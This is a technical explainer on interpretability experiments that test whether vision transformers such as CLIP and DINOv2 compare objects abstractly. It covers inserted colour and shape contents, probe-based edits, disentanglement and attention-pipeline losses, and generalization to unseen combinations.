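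| Original image | Inserted contents | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue circle ("different") | One new colour, in both circles | same |
| Two red circles ("same") | Two new colours, one in each circle | different |

The test for shape works the same way, starting from a red circle and a red star or from two red circles. Both directions are needed because, as with the colour swaps, an edit that only damaged the tokens and made the model always answer "different" would then score 50 per cent. Only scores above that count as success.

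Lepori and colleagues first recorded what the subspaces held for objects in the validation images, then made the new contents in four ways. The examples below represent each colour with two invented numbers, with red at (2, 4) and black at (6, 0).

| Source | Recipe | Example | Success in CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Sum of the contents of two random objects | (8, 4) | Highest |
| Interpolated | Average of the contents of two random objects | (4, 2) | Moderate |
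| Sampled | Each number drawn separately from a bell curve fitted to the recorded values | (5.1, 3.6) | Limited |
| Random | Each number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | (−0.4, 1.2) | None |

All the insertions work best at layers 2 and 3, towards the end of the perceptual stage. They fail in later layers, but so does swapping in ordinary colours, so this failure is not evidence against an abstract comparison. DINOv2 gives the same results, and those for the other models are largely similar.

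A list of stored matches has no entry for the sum of red and black, so success with added contents is evidence against memorization and suggests that the model can compare new values. But a model could also pass this test with a list, by rounding each new colour to the nearest of its 16 familiar ones and looking up the result. Two identical colours would always round to the same entry, and two different ones usually would not. An experimenter could test for this by inserting two different colours that are both closer to red than to any other familiar colour, which a model that rounds would classify as "same".

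### Why sums work better than averages

The average of two vectors is half their sum, so for any pair of objects, the added and interpolated contents point in the same direction and differ only in length. The model still handles the added ones better.

The likely reason is that averaging makes colours more alike. If the objects are drawn independently, two sums are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as two ordinary colours, while two averages are only about 0.7 times as far apart. A model that answers "same" whenever two objects are similar enough would sometimes mistake two different averages for a match. The 2023 experiments suggested that fine-tuned CLIP uses such a similarity threshold. If this explanation is right, most of the errors with interpolated contents should occur on images that ought to become "different". Scoring the two directions separately would test this.

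### Why sampled and random contents fail

Random contents may have the wrong length. In a subspace of 100 dimensions, a vector drawn from the standard normal distribution has a length of about $\sqrt{100} = 10$, regardless of the length of real colour vectors. If real colour vectors have a length of 2, the inserted colour is five times too large. The layers normalise each token before processing it, so an oversized colour also shrinks the token's other contents, including the shape. If real colour vectors have a length of 50, the inserted colour is only a fifth as long as it should be.

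Size is a poor explanation for the result with the sampled contents, because each dimension keeps its natural average and spread. But sampling each dimension separately loses the way the dimensions vary together. For example, if red is (1, 1), blue is (3, 3) and green is (5, 5), drawing the two numbers separately can produce (1, 5). Each number is ordinary for its position, but the pair doesn't resemble any of the three colours.

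This problem gets worse with more dimensions. The averages for 16 colours can differ from one another in at most 15 directions. If the learned subspace had 100 dimensions with equal spread in each, only about 15 per cent of the variation produced by separate sampling would fall in the directions that distinguish the colours.

Another possible cause is how Lepori and colleagues inserted the contents. In models with 16-pixel patches, they built added and interpolated contents patch by patch, so the top right patch of an object received contents from the top right patches of two recorded objects. But they copied a single sampled or random vector into all four patches of an object, and the four patches of a real object are never identical. In CLIP with 32-pixel patches, each object occupies one token, so nothing is copied across patches, and the results are broadly similar. The copying is therefore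 unlikely to be the main cause.

### A comparison that works only in its own subspace

A simple similarity function could produce this mixture of success and failure. Suppose the model compares two colour vectors $a$ and $b$ by computing

$$s(a,b) = a^{\top} M b$$

and answers "same" if the result is at least 0.9. The matrix $M$ is learned. The score that an attention head gives to a pair of tokens has the same form.

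Suppose also that colours have three numbers and a length of 1, but the training colours differ only in the first two numbers. The model might then learn a matrix that ignores the third:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Score | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | same | same |
| Red (1, 0, 0) | Blue (0, 1, 0) | 0 | different | different |
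| New colour (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Same new colour | 1 | same | same |
| New colour (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Blue (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | different | different |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | different | same |
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, −2) | 1 | same | different |

The model handles the new colour correctly because that colour is a mixture of red and blue. It fails on the last two pairs because it doesn't use the third number. The model can therefore compare new values without having memorized objects, but it can't correctly compare every pair of vectors. Lepori and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although nobody has shown that the ViTs use this function.

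Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $M$ makes the score depend on the ignored direction too. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues made this change to the corresponding matrix in each attention head, replacing $M$ with $M + cI$ in this notation, where $c$ is a single learned number. With $c = 1$, the score of (0, 0, 1) against itself rises from 0 to 1, while the score of the last pair falls from 1 to −2. On several tasks with abstract symbols, transformers with this change needed about a tenth as much training data.

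### Turning a "same" pair into a "different" one

The other test concerns a model's judgment of each pair in RMTS. If the model represents this judgment in the same way for all objects, a single edit should be able to reverse it for any pair.

Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to classify a pair of objects as "same" or "different" from their tokens. The probe learns one direction for each answer, $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{diff}}$. It multiplies the token vectors by both directions and picks the answer with the higher score.

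A linear probe like this cannot compare the objects, because it only adds up a separate score for each one. Such a sum cannot separate matching pairs from mismatched ones, just as adding patch scores could not separate two car patches or two boat patches from one of each. If the probe does well on all combinations, the model must already have passed information between the objects.

For example, an image might show two red circles as the display pair and two blue squares as the sample pair. The objects within each pair match, so the correct answer is "same". At layer 5, the experimenter adds $d_{\text{diff}}$ to the tokens of the red circles and lets the remaining layers run. The experimenter does not change the image or the tokens of the blue squares.

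| Vector added to the red circles | Judgment on the circles | Judgment on the squares | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | same | same | same |
| $d_{\text{diff}}$ | different | same | different |
| $d_{\text{same}}$ (control) | same | same | same |

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a token is (1, 5), where the first number represents the judgment and the second represents "red circle", and suppose $d_{\text{same}}$ is (2, 0) and $d_{\text{diff}}$ is (−2, 0). The token scores 2 for "same" and −2 for "different". Adding $d_{\text{diff}}$ gives (−1, 5), which reverses the scores and leaves the "red circle" number unchanged. Adding $d_{\text{same}}$ gives (3, 5), which still counts as "same".

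In CLIP, adding $d_{\text{diff}}$ at layer 5 reliably flips the final answer, while the control has little effect at any layer. The same vector flips the answer for both red circles and green stars, which would not be possible if the model represented "two red circles match" and "two green stars match" in unrelated ways.

This is good evidence that the judgment does not depend on the particular objects, but the probe learned its directions from the same 256 objects that appear in the test images. Training the probe on pairs of some shapes and applying the edit to pairs of other shapes would be a harder test.

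The control also doesn't show how the model reacts to an unfamiliar change, because adding $d_{\text{same}}$ to a matching pair pushes the tokens further in a direction where they already lie. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a better test for general damage. Grant and colleagues suggest another safeguard, which is to move the edited vector back into the range of natural examples. This made the flip disappear in the small network where their edit worked only by activating a normally silent unit. An experimenter could similarly move the edited tokens for the red circles into the range of real mismatched pairs at layer 5 and check whether the answer still flips.

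### Why the probe keeps working after the edit fails

The probe reaches its highest accuracy around layer 5 and stays there through the rest of CLIP. The edit succeeds at layer 5, but its success rate drops sharply in later layers. In those layers, the probe can still decode from the tokens whether the pair matches, but changing the tokens along the probe's direction no longer changes the answer.

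The simplest explanation is that the model has already used the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, would call such information "leftover" from earlier processing. In CLIP, attention between the two pairs peaks after layer 5. Once the other pair's tokens have received the judgment, changing the original copy may come too late.

A similar gap appears in a ViT that counts objects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT on images of one to ten black shapes until it made no errors. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from a single object token with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing object tokens there had no effect on the answer.

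In the middle layers, by contrast, Huang and Chang found that probes read the count from object tokens poorly, yet replacing one of these tokens could change the answer. For instance, when they replaced a square's token in a one-object image with the same square's token from a two-object image, the model answered "two". They tentatively suggest that attention collects partial information from the object tokens and passes it to the classification token, which determines the answer in the final layers. Replacing the classification token changed the answer only in those layers, although probes could read the count from it much earlier.

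The probe could also be at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a probe can predict well while relying on directions that the model doesn't use. They studied linear probes that predict a number. If one describes the model's vectors along uncorrelated directions, the weight that such a probe puts on each direction is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

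where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Suppose the model uses a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Another direction, which it doesn't use, has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so an edit along the probe's direction mostly changes something irrelevant. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

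Emneby and colleagues found the same effect in the language model Llama-2-7B, using probes for people's birth years. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, then compared the decade of birth the model predicted with the second person's decade of birth. The squared error was 13.7 for the unregularized probe, the same as with no edit. It fell to 7.1 with a well-chosen penalty and 6.4 with DAS. Yet the unregularized probe was the best of the three at predicting birth years. The probe in RMTS sorts pairs into two classes, so these results may not carry over directly.

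*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguished the features that a probe relied on from those that the model's output was sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the output much more often than removing features that only the probe relied on.

An edit could also fail because one direction is too few. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends trying a larger subspace after such a failure, although this also had no selective effect in one of its models.

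Swapping whole tokens would help distinguish these explanations. The test would use a base image in which both pairs match and a source image in which both pairs are mismatched, so the correct answer is "same" for both images. At layer 8, it would replace all the tokens of the base image's display pair with those from the source. If the model still uses these tokens to judge the pair, its answer should change to "different", because one pair is now mismatched and the other matches. That change would suggest that the probe's direction was the problem, and it could not come from copying the source image's final answer, which is also "same". If the answer stays "same", the model probably no longer uses the judgment in those tokens.

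### Models without a single "different" direction

The edit works extremely well in DINOv2, and CLIP with 32-pixel patches gives results similar to the 16-pixel version. It works much less well in the models pretrained with DINO, ImageNet labels or MAE. Halving or doubling the added vector made little difference for the DINO and ImageNet models. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these three models don't use one representation of "same" and one of "different" for all objects.

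That is plausible, but the models must judge the pairs somehow, since they score far above chance on RMTS. They might use separate directions for a mismatch in colour and a mismatch in shape, and then no single vector would work for every pair. Or the probe might have found the wrong direction, as in Emneby and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the edit with one direction per property, and with DAS in place of the probe, would test both possibilities. It would also help to trace the judgment to individual heads, as Minegishi and colleagues did for relational choices in larger vision-language models.

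Inserting colours and shapes produces largely similar results in all the models, but editing the judgment works well only in CLIP and DINOv2, the two models with the clearest stages. A model can apparently compare new combinations of familiar features without representing the result in the same way for all objects.

### How abstract is "somewhat abstract"?

Lepori and colleagues describe the comparison as "somewhat abstract". In research on symbols, Boix-Adserà and colleagues set a stricter standard. A model trained on AA, BB, AB and BA must also judge CC and CD correctly, even though C and D never appeared in training. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can meet this standard if its training examples are numerous and varied enough, and that ordinary fully connected networks cannot.

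The result for fully connected networks depends on how the symbols are encoded. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) explains that when each symbol has its own input unit, that unit stays at zero until the symbol first appears. Training therefore never adjusts the weights attached to a new symbol's unit, so the network's response to that symbol is unpredictable. Random vectors avoid this problem because they use every input unit. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of ten-number vectors, and it became nearly perfect on vectors absent from training after somewhat more than 1,000 examples.

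They also give a hand-built network that can compare any two vectors. For vectors of two numbers, it computes

$$|a_1 - b_1| + |a_2 - b_2|,$$

which is zero only if the vectors are identical. The calculation involves no stored objects and ignores no direction. If the ViTs compared colours in this way, two identical random vectors would produce exactly zero. The failure of random contents is therefore some evidence against such a comparison, although the wrong size could still disrupt the token before the comparison takes place.

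Even success with random vectors doesn't establish that a network can compare any two vectors. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, describe a hand-built network that adds up the numbers in each vector and compares only the totals, $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$f = |t_1 + t_2| - \rho\,|t_1 - t_2|.$$

The network answers "same" if $f$ is positive. Identical vectors have equal totals, so the second term is zero and the answer is correct unless the total is zero. Two different random vectors rarely have nearly equal totals. With $\rho = 10$, the network is correct on about 94 per cent of such pairs, and increasing $\rho$ brings this arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. But it also answers "same" for (1, 2) and (2, 1), because both add up to 3, and random tests would almost never reveal this mistake.

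A more modest interpretation is that the ViTs have learned only to measure how similar two objects are in familiar features. This explains the insertion results well, because mixtures of familiar colours stay within the measure's range, averages are harder to tell apart, and random vectors fall outside that range.

The deflationary reading may also explain the direction for "different". A low similarity score could be represented in the same way for every pair, so adding $d_{\text{diff}}$ might only lower the measured similarity. To check this, an experimenter could compare the probe's scores for pairs that differ in one property with its scores for pairs that differ in both. Under the deflationary reading, pairs with one mismatch should score closer to "same" than pairs with two, whereas a yes-or-no judgment should produce similar scores for both kinds.

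The last step of RMTS doesn't require a comparison that works on arbitrary inputs either. Each pair is "same" or "different", so there are only four combinations, and the model could learn just those four.

Still, a comparison isn't trivial just because it is limited to familiar features. People can't see ultraviolet light, so they may judge two flowers identical even though a bee could tell them apart, but this doesn't mean they lack the concept of sameness. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, who held in 1948 that the use of symbols depends on recognising similarity, rather than the reverse. On that view, a learned similarity measure could be part of how a system comes to handle abstract relations.

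The evidence for each claim, at least in CLIP, is as follows:

| Claim | Inserted shapes and colours | Edited judgment in RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not memorized objects | Supports it, unless the model rounds to familiar values | Supports it, since one edit works across pairs |
| It can compare new values built from familiar features | Supports it, most clearly for added contents | Doesn't test it, since the objects are familiar |
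| It can compare any two vectors | Counts against it, though random contents may be an unfair test | Doesn't test it |

CLIP's high accuracy on entirely new shapes and colours further supports the claims about memorization and new values. "Somewhat abstract" is a fair description of this evidence, but it would be too strong if it meant that the model treats shapes and colours as arbitrary symbols.

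### What fine-tuning leaves unknown

Both tests examined models after fine-tuning, which consisted of 200 passes through 6,400 same–different images, or 1.28 million examples per model. CLIP may have been able to compare objects before fine-tuning, or pretraining may have provided only good representations of shape and colour, and fine-tuning added the comparison. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the success of such models to pretraining on large amounts of natural data, which fits either possibility.

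Studies of other networks provide some evidence for each possibility. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some attention heads in pretrained GPT-2 had matrices with a strong diagonal, much like the $cI$ term that they added by hand. Such heads respond when two tokens are alike, which might help explain why the pretrained model learned a task with abstract patterns better than one starting from random weights. But in Geiger and colleagues' experiments, networks also learned equality faster after pretraining on properties of single objects, which involved no comparisons. Good representations can therefore speed up learning even when the comparison itself is new.

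In Tong and Pehlevan's experiments, networks whose internal representations changed a lot during training learned to compare new symbols from few examples. Their approximate formula predicts about 97 per cent accuracy after training on five symbols. Networks whose representations barely changed needed many more, up to a number that grows with the square of the vector's length. Measuring how far fine-tuning moves CLIP's object tokens at each layer would show where it changes the model most.

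A more direct test would be to train the RMTS probe on CLIP before any fine-tuning. If the probe could distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones for shapes and colours it wasn't trained on, pretraining alone must have led the model to compare objects. If the probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent sameness in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

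## Tracing poor generalization to one stage or the other

CLIP and DINOv2 have the clearest stages and the highest scores, which suggests that the other models generalize poorly because one of their stages is weak. To look for evidence of this, Lepori and colleagues checked whether models that represent shape and colour separately do better on unfamiliar objects. They also modified training to encourage the stages to form in models that lacked them.

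### Training on 32 combinations

To measure generalization, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on images in which each of the 16 shapes appears in only two colours. The models therefore saw only 32 of the 256 combinations during this training. There were three test sets:

- Familiar combinations: the 32 training objects in new images.
- New combinations: objects such as a blue star, when training included blue circles and red stars but no blue stars.
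- New shapes and colours: objects whose shape and colour were both absent from training.

A model could easily memorize this training set, because the 32 objects form only 32 matching pairs, and each pair appears about 100 times in the usual 3,200 "same" images. But memorizing those pairs would not help it judge two blue stars.

| Pretraining | Discrimination, familiar | Discrimination, new combinations | RMTS, familiar | RMTS, new combinations |
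|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 92.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| None (from scratch) | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On RMTS, the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models all score about 85 per cent on new combinations. The ImageNet and DINO models score 8 to 10 points higher on familiar combinations, but MAE does no better on them. MAE therefore seems to have trouble with the task in general, and a fault that affects only new combinations would not explain its score.

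Some of these figures may contain copying errors. On discrimination, four of the five pretrained models each have exactly the same score on familiar and new combinations. If each test set contains 6,400 images, even a model that is equally good at both would get identical scores at most about one time in five. MAE's two RMTS scores are also identical, which may be another copying error.

If each colour appears with two shapes in training and the test pairs are a uniform sample, a model that compared only colour would score 97.1 per cent on discrimination and 94.3 per cent on RMTS, the same as with all 256 combinations. CLIP's 98.3 per cent on RMTS is well above that score, but DINOv2's 94.7 per cent is only slightly above it.

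The published tables give scores on entirely new shapes and colours only for CLIP with 32-pixel patches. After training on 32 combinations, it scored 98.0 per cent on discrimination and 86.2 per cent on RMTS. After training on all 256, it scored 95.8 and 90.5 per cent, so the narrower training lowered only the RMTS score.

### Does separating shape and colour predict accuracy?

Lepori and colleagues gave each model a disentanglement score based on colour and shape swaps made with distributed alignment search (DAS). The score is the average of the success rates for colour swaps and shape swaps, each taken at the layer where it was highest. Models with higher scores were more accurate on all three test sets.

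This correlation is weak evidence that disentanglement causes generalization. It is based on only six models for discrimination and five for RMTS, where the researchers left out the from-scratch model because it performed at chance. Pretraining scale also predicts accuracy well. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the logarithm of the number of pretraining images and RMTS accuracy on new combinations is 0.90 across the five pretrained models. Pretraining on more images might make a model better at both separating shape from colour and comparing objects, without one improvement causing the other.

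The disentanglement score also partly measures generalization. To turn a red circle blue, the experimenter might take the colour from a blue star that the model never saw in training. The swap then works only if the model encodes the star's colour correctly, which is part of what the new-combination test measures. The swaps don't change the model's weights, so they can't have raised its accuracy. But Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps make the correlation between the score and accuracy on new combinations less surprising. Taking colours and shapes only from the 32 familiar objects would remove this overlap between the two measures.

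There is newer evidence for the link from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They asked what a model's vectors must look like if simple linear classifiers, trained on a few combinations, are to recognise each property in all combinations. They also required the classifiers to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For properties with two values each, they proved that the vectors must be sums of separate parts,

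$$z_{\text{shape, colour}} = u_{\text{shape}} + v_{\text{colour}},$$

and that changing the shape must move the vector at right angles to changing the colour.

For example, suppose a model represents a red circle as (2, 1), a blue circle as (2, 4) and a red star as (5, 1). Changing red to blue adds (0, 3), and changing a circle to a star adds (3, 0), so a blue star must be (5, 4). Classifiers trained on the other three objects can then recognise its colour and shape. The vectors in CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (another image–text model) partly had this structure, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

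The theorem shows that separate codes are necessary for this kind of generalization, but not that they are sufficient. It also applies to classifiers that identify a property, whereas a same–different model has to compare the properties of two objects. That comparison could fail on new combinations even when the codes are good.

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed a failure of this kind in image generation. They trained a network to draw a bright spot at a position given by two separately encoded coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The training images covered every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but none had a spot in the central region. When given coordinates in that region, the network drew several spots. It apparently superimposed memorized training images that matched either $x$ or $y$, because its later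 layers had mixed the two coordinates again.

The networks succeeded when Liang and colleagues made them draw each coordinate separately, either by changing the architecture or by selecting the training images. Drawing a spot is quite different from comparing objects, but a ViT could have the same problem. It might hold shape and colour separately at layer 3 and mix them before the comparison.

### Two stages and chance accuracy on realistic scenes

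A model with both stages can still fail to generalize. On rendered scenes of objects on a table, DINOv2 scored only 48.0 per cent, while CLIP scored 93.9. Lepori and colleagues built the scenes from 16 three-dimensional objects with different shapes, colours and textures. The images show 16 matching and 16 mismatched pairs, each in eight arrangements and from four camera angles. Each object is also rotated at random, and eleven of the objects look different when rotated, so two copies of the same object may look quite unlike each other.

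Both models, fine-tuned on all 256 combinations of the flat shapes, showed two stages of attention on these scenes. In CLIP, attention within objects, between objects, and to the background peaked at the same layers as on the flat shapes. DINOv2's pattern was looser, and Lepori and colleagues suggest this may explain its poor score.

Alternatively, DINOv2 may compare the objects reasonably well but set the threshold for "same" in the wrong place. Tartaglini and colleagues found this problem in their 2023 models. One of them, a CLIP ViT fine-tuned on handwritten characters and tested on irregular outlines, had an accuracy of only 55.3 per cent but an AUC of 0.93, so it nearly always gave "same" images higher scores than "different" images. A different threshold would have made this model far more accurate.

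Suppose a hypothetical model answers "same" when the similarity of two objects is above 0.9. On the realistic scenes, matching objects might have a similarity of about 0.7 because of rotation and lighting, and mismatched objects about 0.4. The model would answer "different" every time and score 50 per cent, but with a threshold of 0.55 it would be nearly perfect. Calculating DINOv2's AUC on the scenes would show whether a badly placed threshold caused its errors.

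If the AUC is also near 0.5, the fault could be in grouping patches into objects, in representing unfamiliar objects or in comparing them, and we can't tell which from the attention pattern. Rotation alone is probably not the cause, because most of Tartaglini and colleagues' models improved only slightly when matching objects were given the same rotation.

CLIP's success also has several possible explanations. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it could come from the number of pretraining images, their diversity, or captions with phrases such as "two of". Such captions could help a model learn to tell matching objects from different ones.

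### Adding the stages through training

If a missing stage causes poor generalization, adding that stage should help. Lepori and colleagues tested this by adding two loss functions when training ViTs from scratch on the 32 combinations. A loss is the quantity that training minimizes, so an additional loss trains the network to do something besides give the right answer.

The disentanglement loss acts on each object's tokens at layer 3. One probe has to read the object's shape from half of a token's 768 numbers, and another has to read its colour from the other half. Leaving out any weighting of the terms, the total loss is

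$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}}(h_{1:384}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{colour}}(h_{385:768}),$$

where $h$ is the token at layer 3. The probes and the network train together, so the network learns to put shape and colour where the probes look for them.

The pipeline loss acts on attention, using the same kinds of attention score as the original analysis. In each of the layers below, the researchers picked four, six or eight heads at random before training and rewarded them for one kind of attention:

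| Part of the pipeline loss | Layers | Rewarded attention |
|---|---|---|
| Within-object | 3, 4 and 5 | To patches of the same object |
| Within-pair | 6 and 7 | To the other object of the pair |
| Between-pair (RMTS only) | 8 and 9 | To the objects of the other pair |

If $\bar{a}_\ell$ is the average score of the chosen heads in layer $\ell$, the loss is the mean of $1-\bar{a}_\ell$ over these layers. For example, if four heads in layer 6 send 30, 50, 40 and 60 per cent of their attention to the other object, their average score is 0.45, so the layer contributes 0.55 to the mean. The loss doesn't specify which of the object's tokens a head should attend to or what information it should copy.

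| Task | Additional loss | Training images | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| RMTS | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
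| RMTS | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss greatly improves discrimination, but RMTS needs both. With the pipeline loss alone, the RMTS model gets 66.1 per cent of its training images right and is at chance on all others, so it seems to have memorized some of the training images.

With the disentanglement loss, discrimination accuracy falls by 8.5 points between familiar and new combinations of shape and colour, compared with 1.6 points with the pipeline loss. This is surprising because the disentanglement loss is meant to separate shape from colour, so it might be expected to help most with new combinations. The drop may be because the loss rewards the network for making shape readable from one half of the token but doesn't penalise it for putting colour there as well. If blue objects in training are always circles or crosses, the shape probe can use colour to narrow the shape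 down to those two, which would mislead it when it is given a blue star.

Errors on single pairs could explain why accuracy drops much lower on RMTS, to 77.4 per cent. That figure corresponds to 87.0 per cent on single pairs by the earlier formula for independent errors, close to the 86.1 per cent that the model achieved on discrimination with the disentanglement loss. The model may therefore have trouble with judging new objects rather than with combining its judgments.

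### Which parts of the losses matter

The researchers also trained models with individual parts of the losses removed. On discrimination, the within-object part alone gave 84.5 per cent on new combinations and the within-pair part alone gave 87.5 per cent, against 92.3 per cent for the two together. The differences on RMTS were much larger:

| Losses used for RMTS | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
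|---|---|---|
| All | 91.4% | 77.4% |
| All except within-object | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| All except between-pair | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Only disentanglement and within-pair | 85.6% | 68.7% |
| All except within-pair | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| All except disentanglement | 50.1% | 50.1% |

The model learns RMTS only when trained with both the disentanglement loss and the within-pair loss. Removing the between-pair loss lowers accuracy by about 8 points, so the model can find some way to compare the two pairs without it.

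Attention within objects may still be important even though removing the within-object loss reduces performance only slightly, because the disentanglement loss also encourages it. A token can represent an object's whole shape at layer 3 only if earlier layers have brought in information from the object's other patches. Measuring attention in the model trained without the within-object loss would show whether attention within objects developed anyway.

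The full RMTS model scores 94.1 per cent on familiar combinations in the paper's main results table but 91.4 per cent in its ablation table, although both tables give 77.4 per cent for new combinations. Swapped digits seem the most likely explanation. The main table also lists a gain of 44 points over the baseline of 50.1 per cent, which fits 94.1. The figures for the disentanglement loss alone also differ, at 54.4 per cent in one table and 49.4 per cent in the other. Differences of a few points between the ablations are therefore hard to interpret, but the difference between 50 per cent and more than 80 is too large for these discrepancies to matter.

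### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

Lepori and colleagues conclude that models can fail at either stage. Adding losses that encourage the stages is enough to make a failing model learn the task, but this doesn't show that the model originally failed because it lacked a stage, since the losses could help in other ways.

The disentanglement loss may work by supplying extra labels. A same–different label gives the network at most one bit of information per image. Labelling the shape and colour of an object drawn uniformly from 32 possibilities gives it five bits, and each image contains two or four objects. To test this explanation, an experimenter could let both probes use all 768 numbers of the token, so that the network receives the same labels but no pressure to keep shape and colour in separate places. If accuracy rose just as much, the separation would not explain the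 improvement.

Another possibility is that the losses speed up learning. The from-scratch model scores about 76 per cent on discrimination on both training images and new combinations, so its main problem is that it hasn't learned the task, rather than that it fails to generalize. On RMTS, it is at chance even on its training images.

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure and a repair unrelated to stages. Each image contains two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. The network has to classify the clothing at the top right if the digits match, and the clothing at the bottom left if they don't. It never receives a label for whether the digits match. In small ViTs that failed, probes could decode the digits from every layer but not which picture the network should classify, so perception looked intact and the comparison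 was missing.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the problem to how attention learns. In the failing networks, attention to the digits was weak and almost uniform. As a result, the weights that produce queries and keys received a training signal about 3 to 10 times smaller than the weights that produce values did, so the networks could hardly learn where to attend.

The remedy, called NormSoftmax, changes how a head scales its scores before turning them into weights. Standard attention divides the scores by a fixed number, 8 in these networks. NormSoftmax divides them by that number or by their own standard deviation, whichever is smaller. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by 8 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06 and makes attention almost uniform, while dividing by 0.5 raises the standard deviation to 1.

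With standard attention, 7 of 10 runs learned the task, after an average of 207 epochs, while all 10 runs with NormSoftmax learned it, after an average of 28. Across a range of learning-rate settings, 4 of 36 standard runs succeeded, compared with all 36 NormSoftmax runs. Simply training for 3,000 epochs also worked in every run.

The ViTs in the 2024 experiments trained for 200 epochs at a very low learning rate, so they may have had the same difficulty. If so, the pipeline loss would help by giving the queries and keys a direct training signal. Training the from-scratch model on RMTS with NormSoftmax, or for much longer, would test this. If the model learned the task without the extra losses, the missing stages would more likely be a result of slow learning than its cause.

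In 2016, Gülçehre and Bengio tested whether networks could judge if three small shapes in an image, each rotated and scaled, were all the same. Standard networks did no better than chance, but a network that was also trained to identify the shapes succeeded. This suggested that the task required help with the perceptual step. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, then solved it without shape labels, using a network with 98.5 per cent fewer parameters and better initialisation, normalisation and optimisation. On the same training set, its error was 1 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent on test images for the earlier network trained with labels. Even a reproduction of the original standard network began to improve after more than 1,000 epochs.

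Changing the learning algorithm can also be enough. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* compares two ways of training the same networks on the same images. Ordinary training minimises the error on each task directly. Meta-learning looks for starting weights $\theta$ that give a low error after a small amount of practice on a task:

$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big).$$

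Here $L_t$ is the error on task $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the practice step. Each task used a different type of shape. With ordinary training, the networks stayed near chance on most tasks. After meta-learning, a six-layer network was almost perfect on new images from the tasks it had trained on. On types of shape left out of training, it reached about 95 per cent or more in seven of ten cases. The network was not explicitly trained to separate shape from colour or to attend in a certain order.

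The learning rate and initial weights can also matter, because they affect how much a network's representations change during training. The amount of change accounted for fast learning in Tong and Pehlevan's experiments.

A better test of the two-stage explanation would compare the pipeline loss with a version that rewards the same kinds of attention in reverse order, with attention between objects first and within objects later. Both versions would give the queries and keys a direct signal, so if only the original order helped, the order of the stages would probably matter. The repairs should also be tried on the pretrained models, because the 2024 experiments tested them only on models trained from scratch and so don't show why the ImageNet and DINO models do worse on new combinations in RMTS.

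### Locating the fault in a new model

Studies of vision-language models separate perception from reasoning in similar ways. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) distinguishes failures to find an object, to extract its properties and to reason about it, as well as cases where expectations from language override the image. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), models name the properties of single items in one test and solve the whole task from a written description in another.

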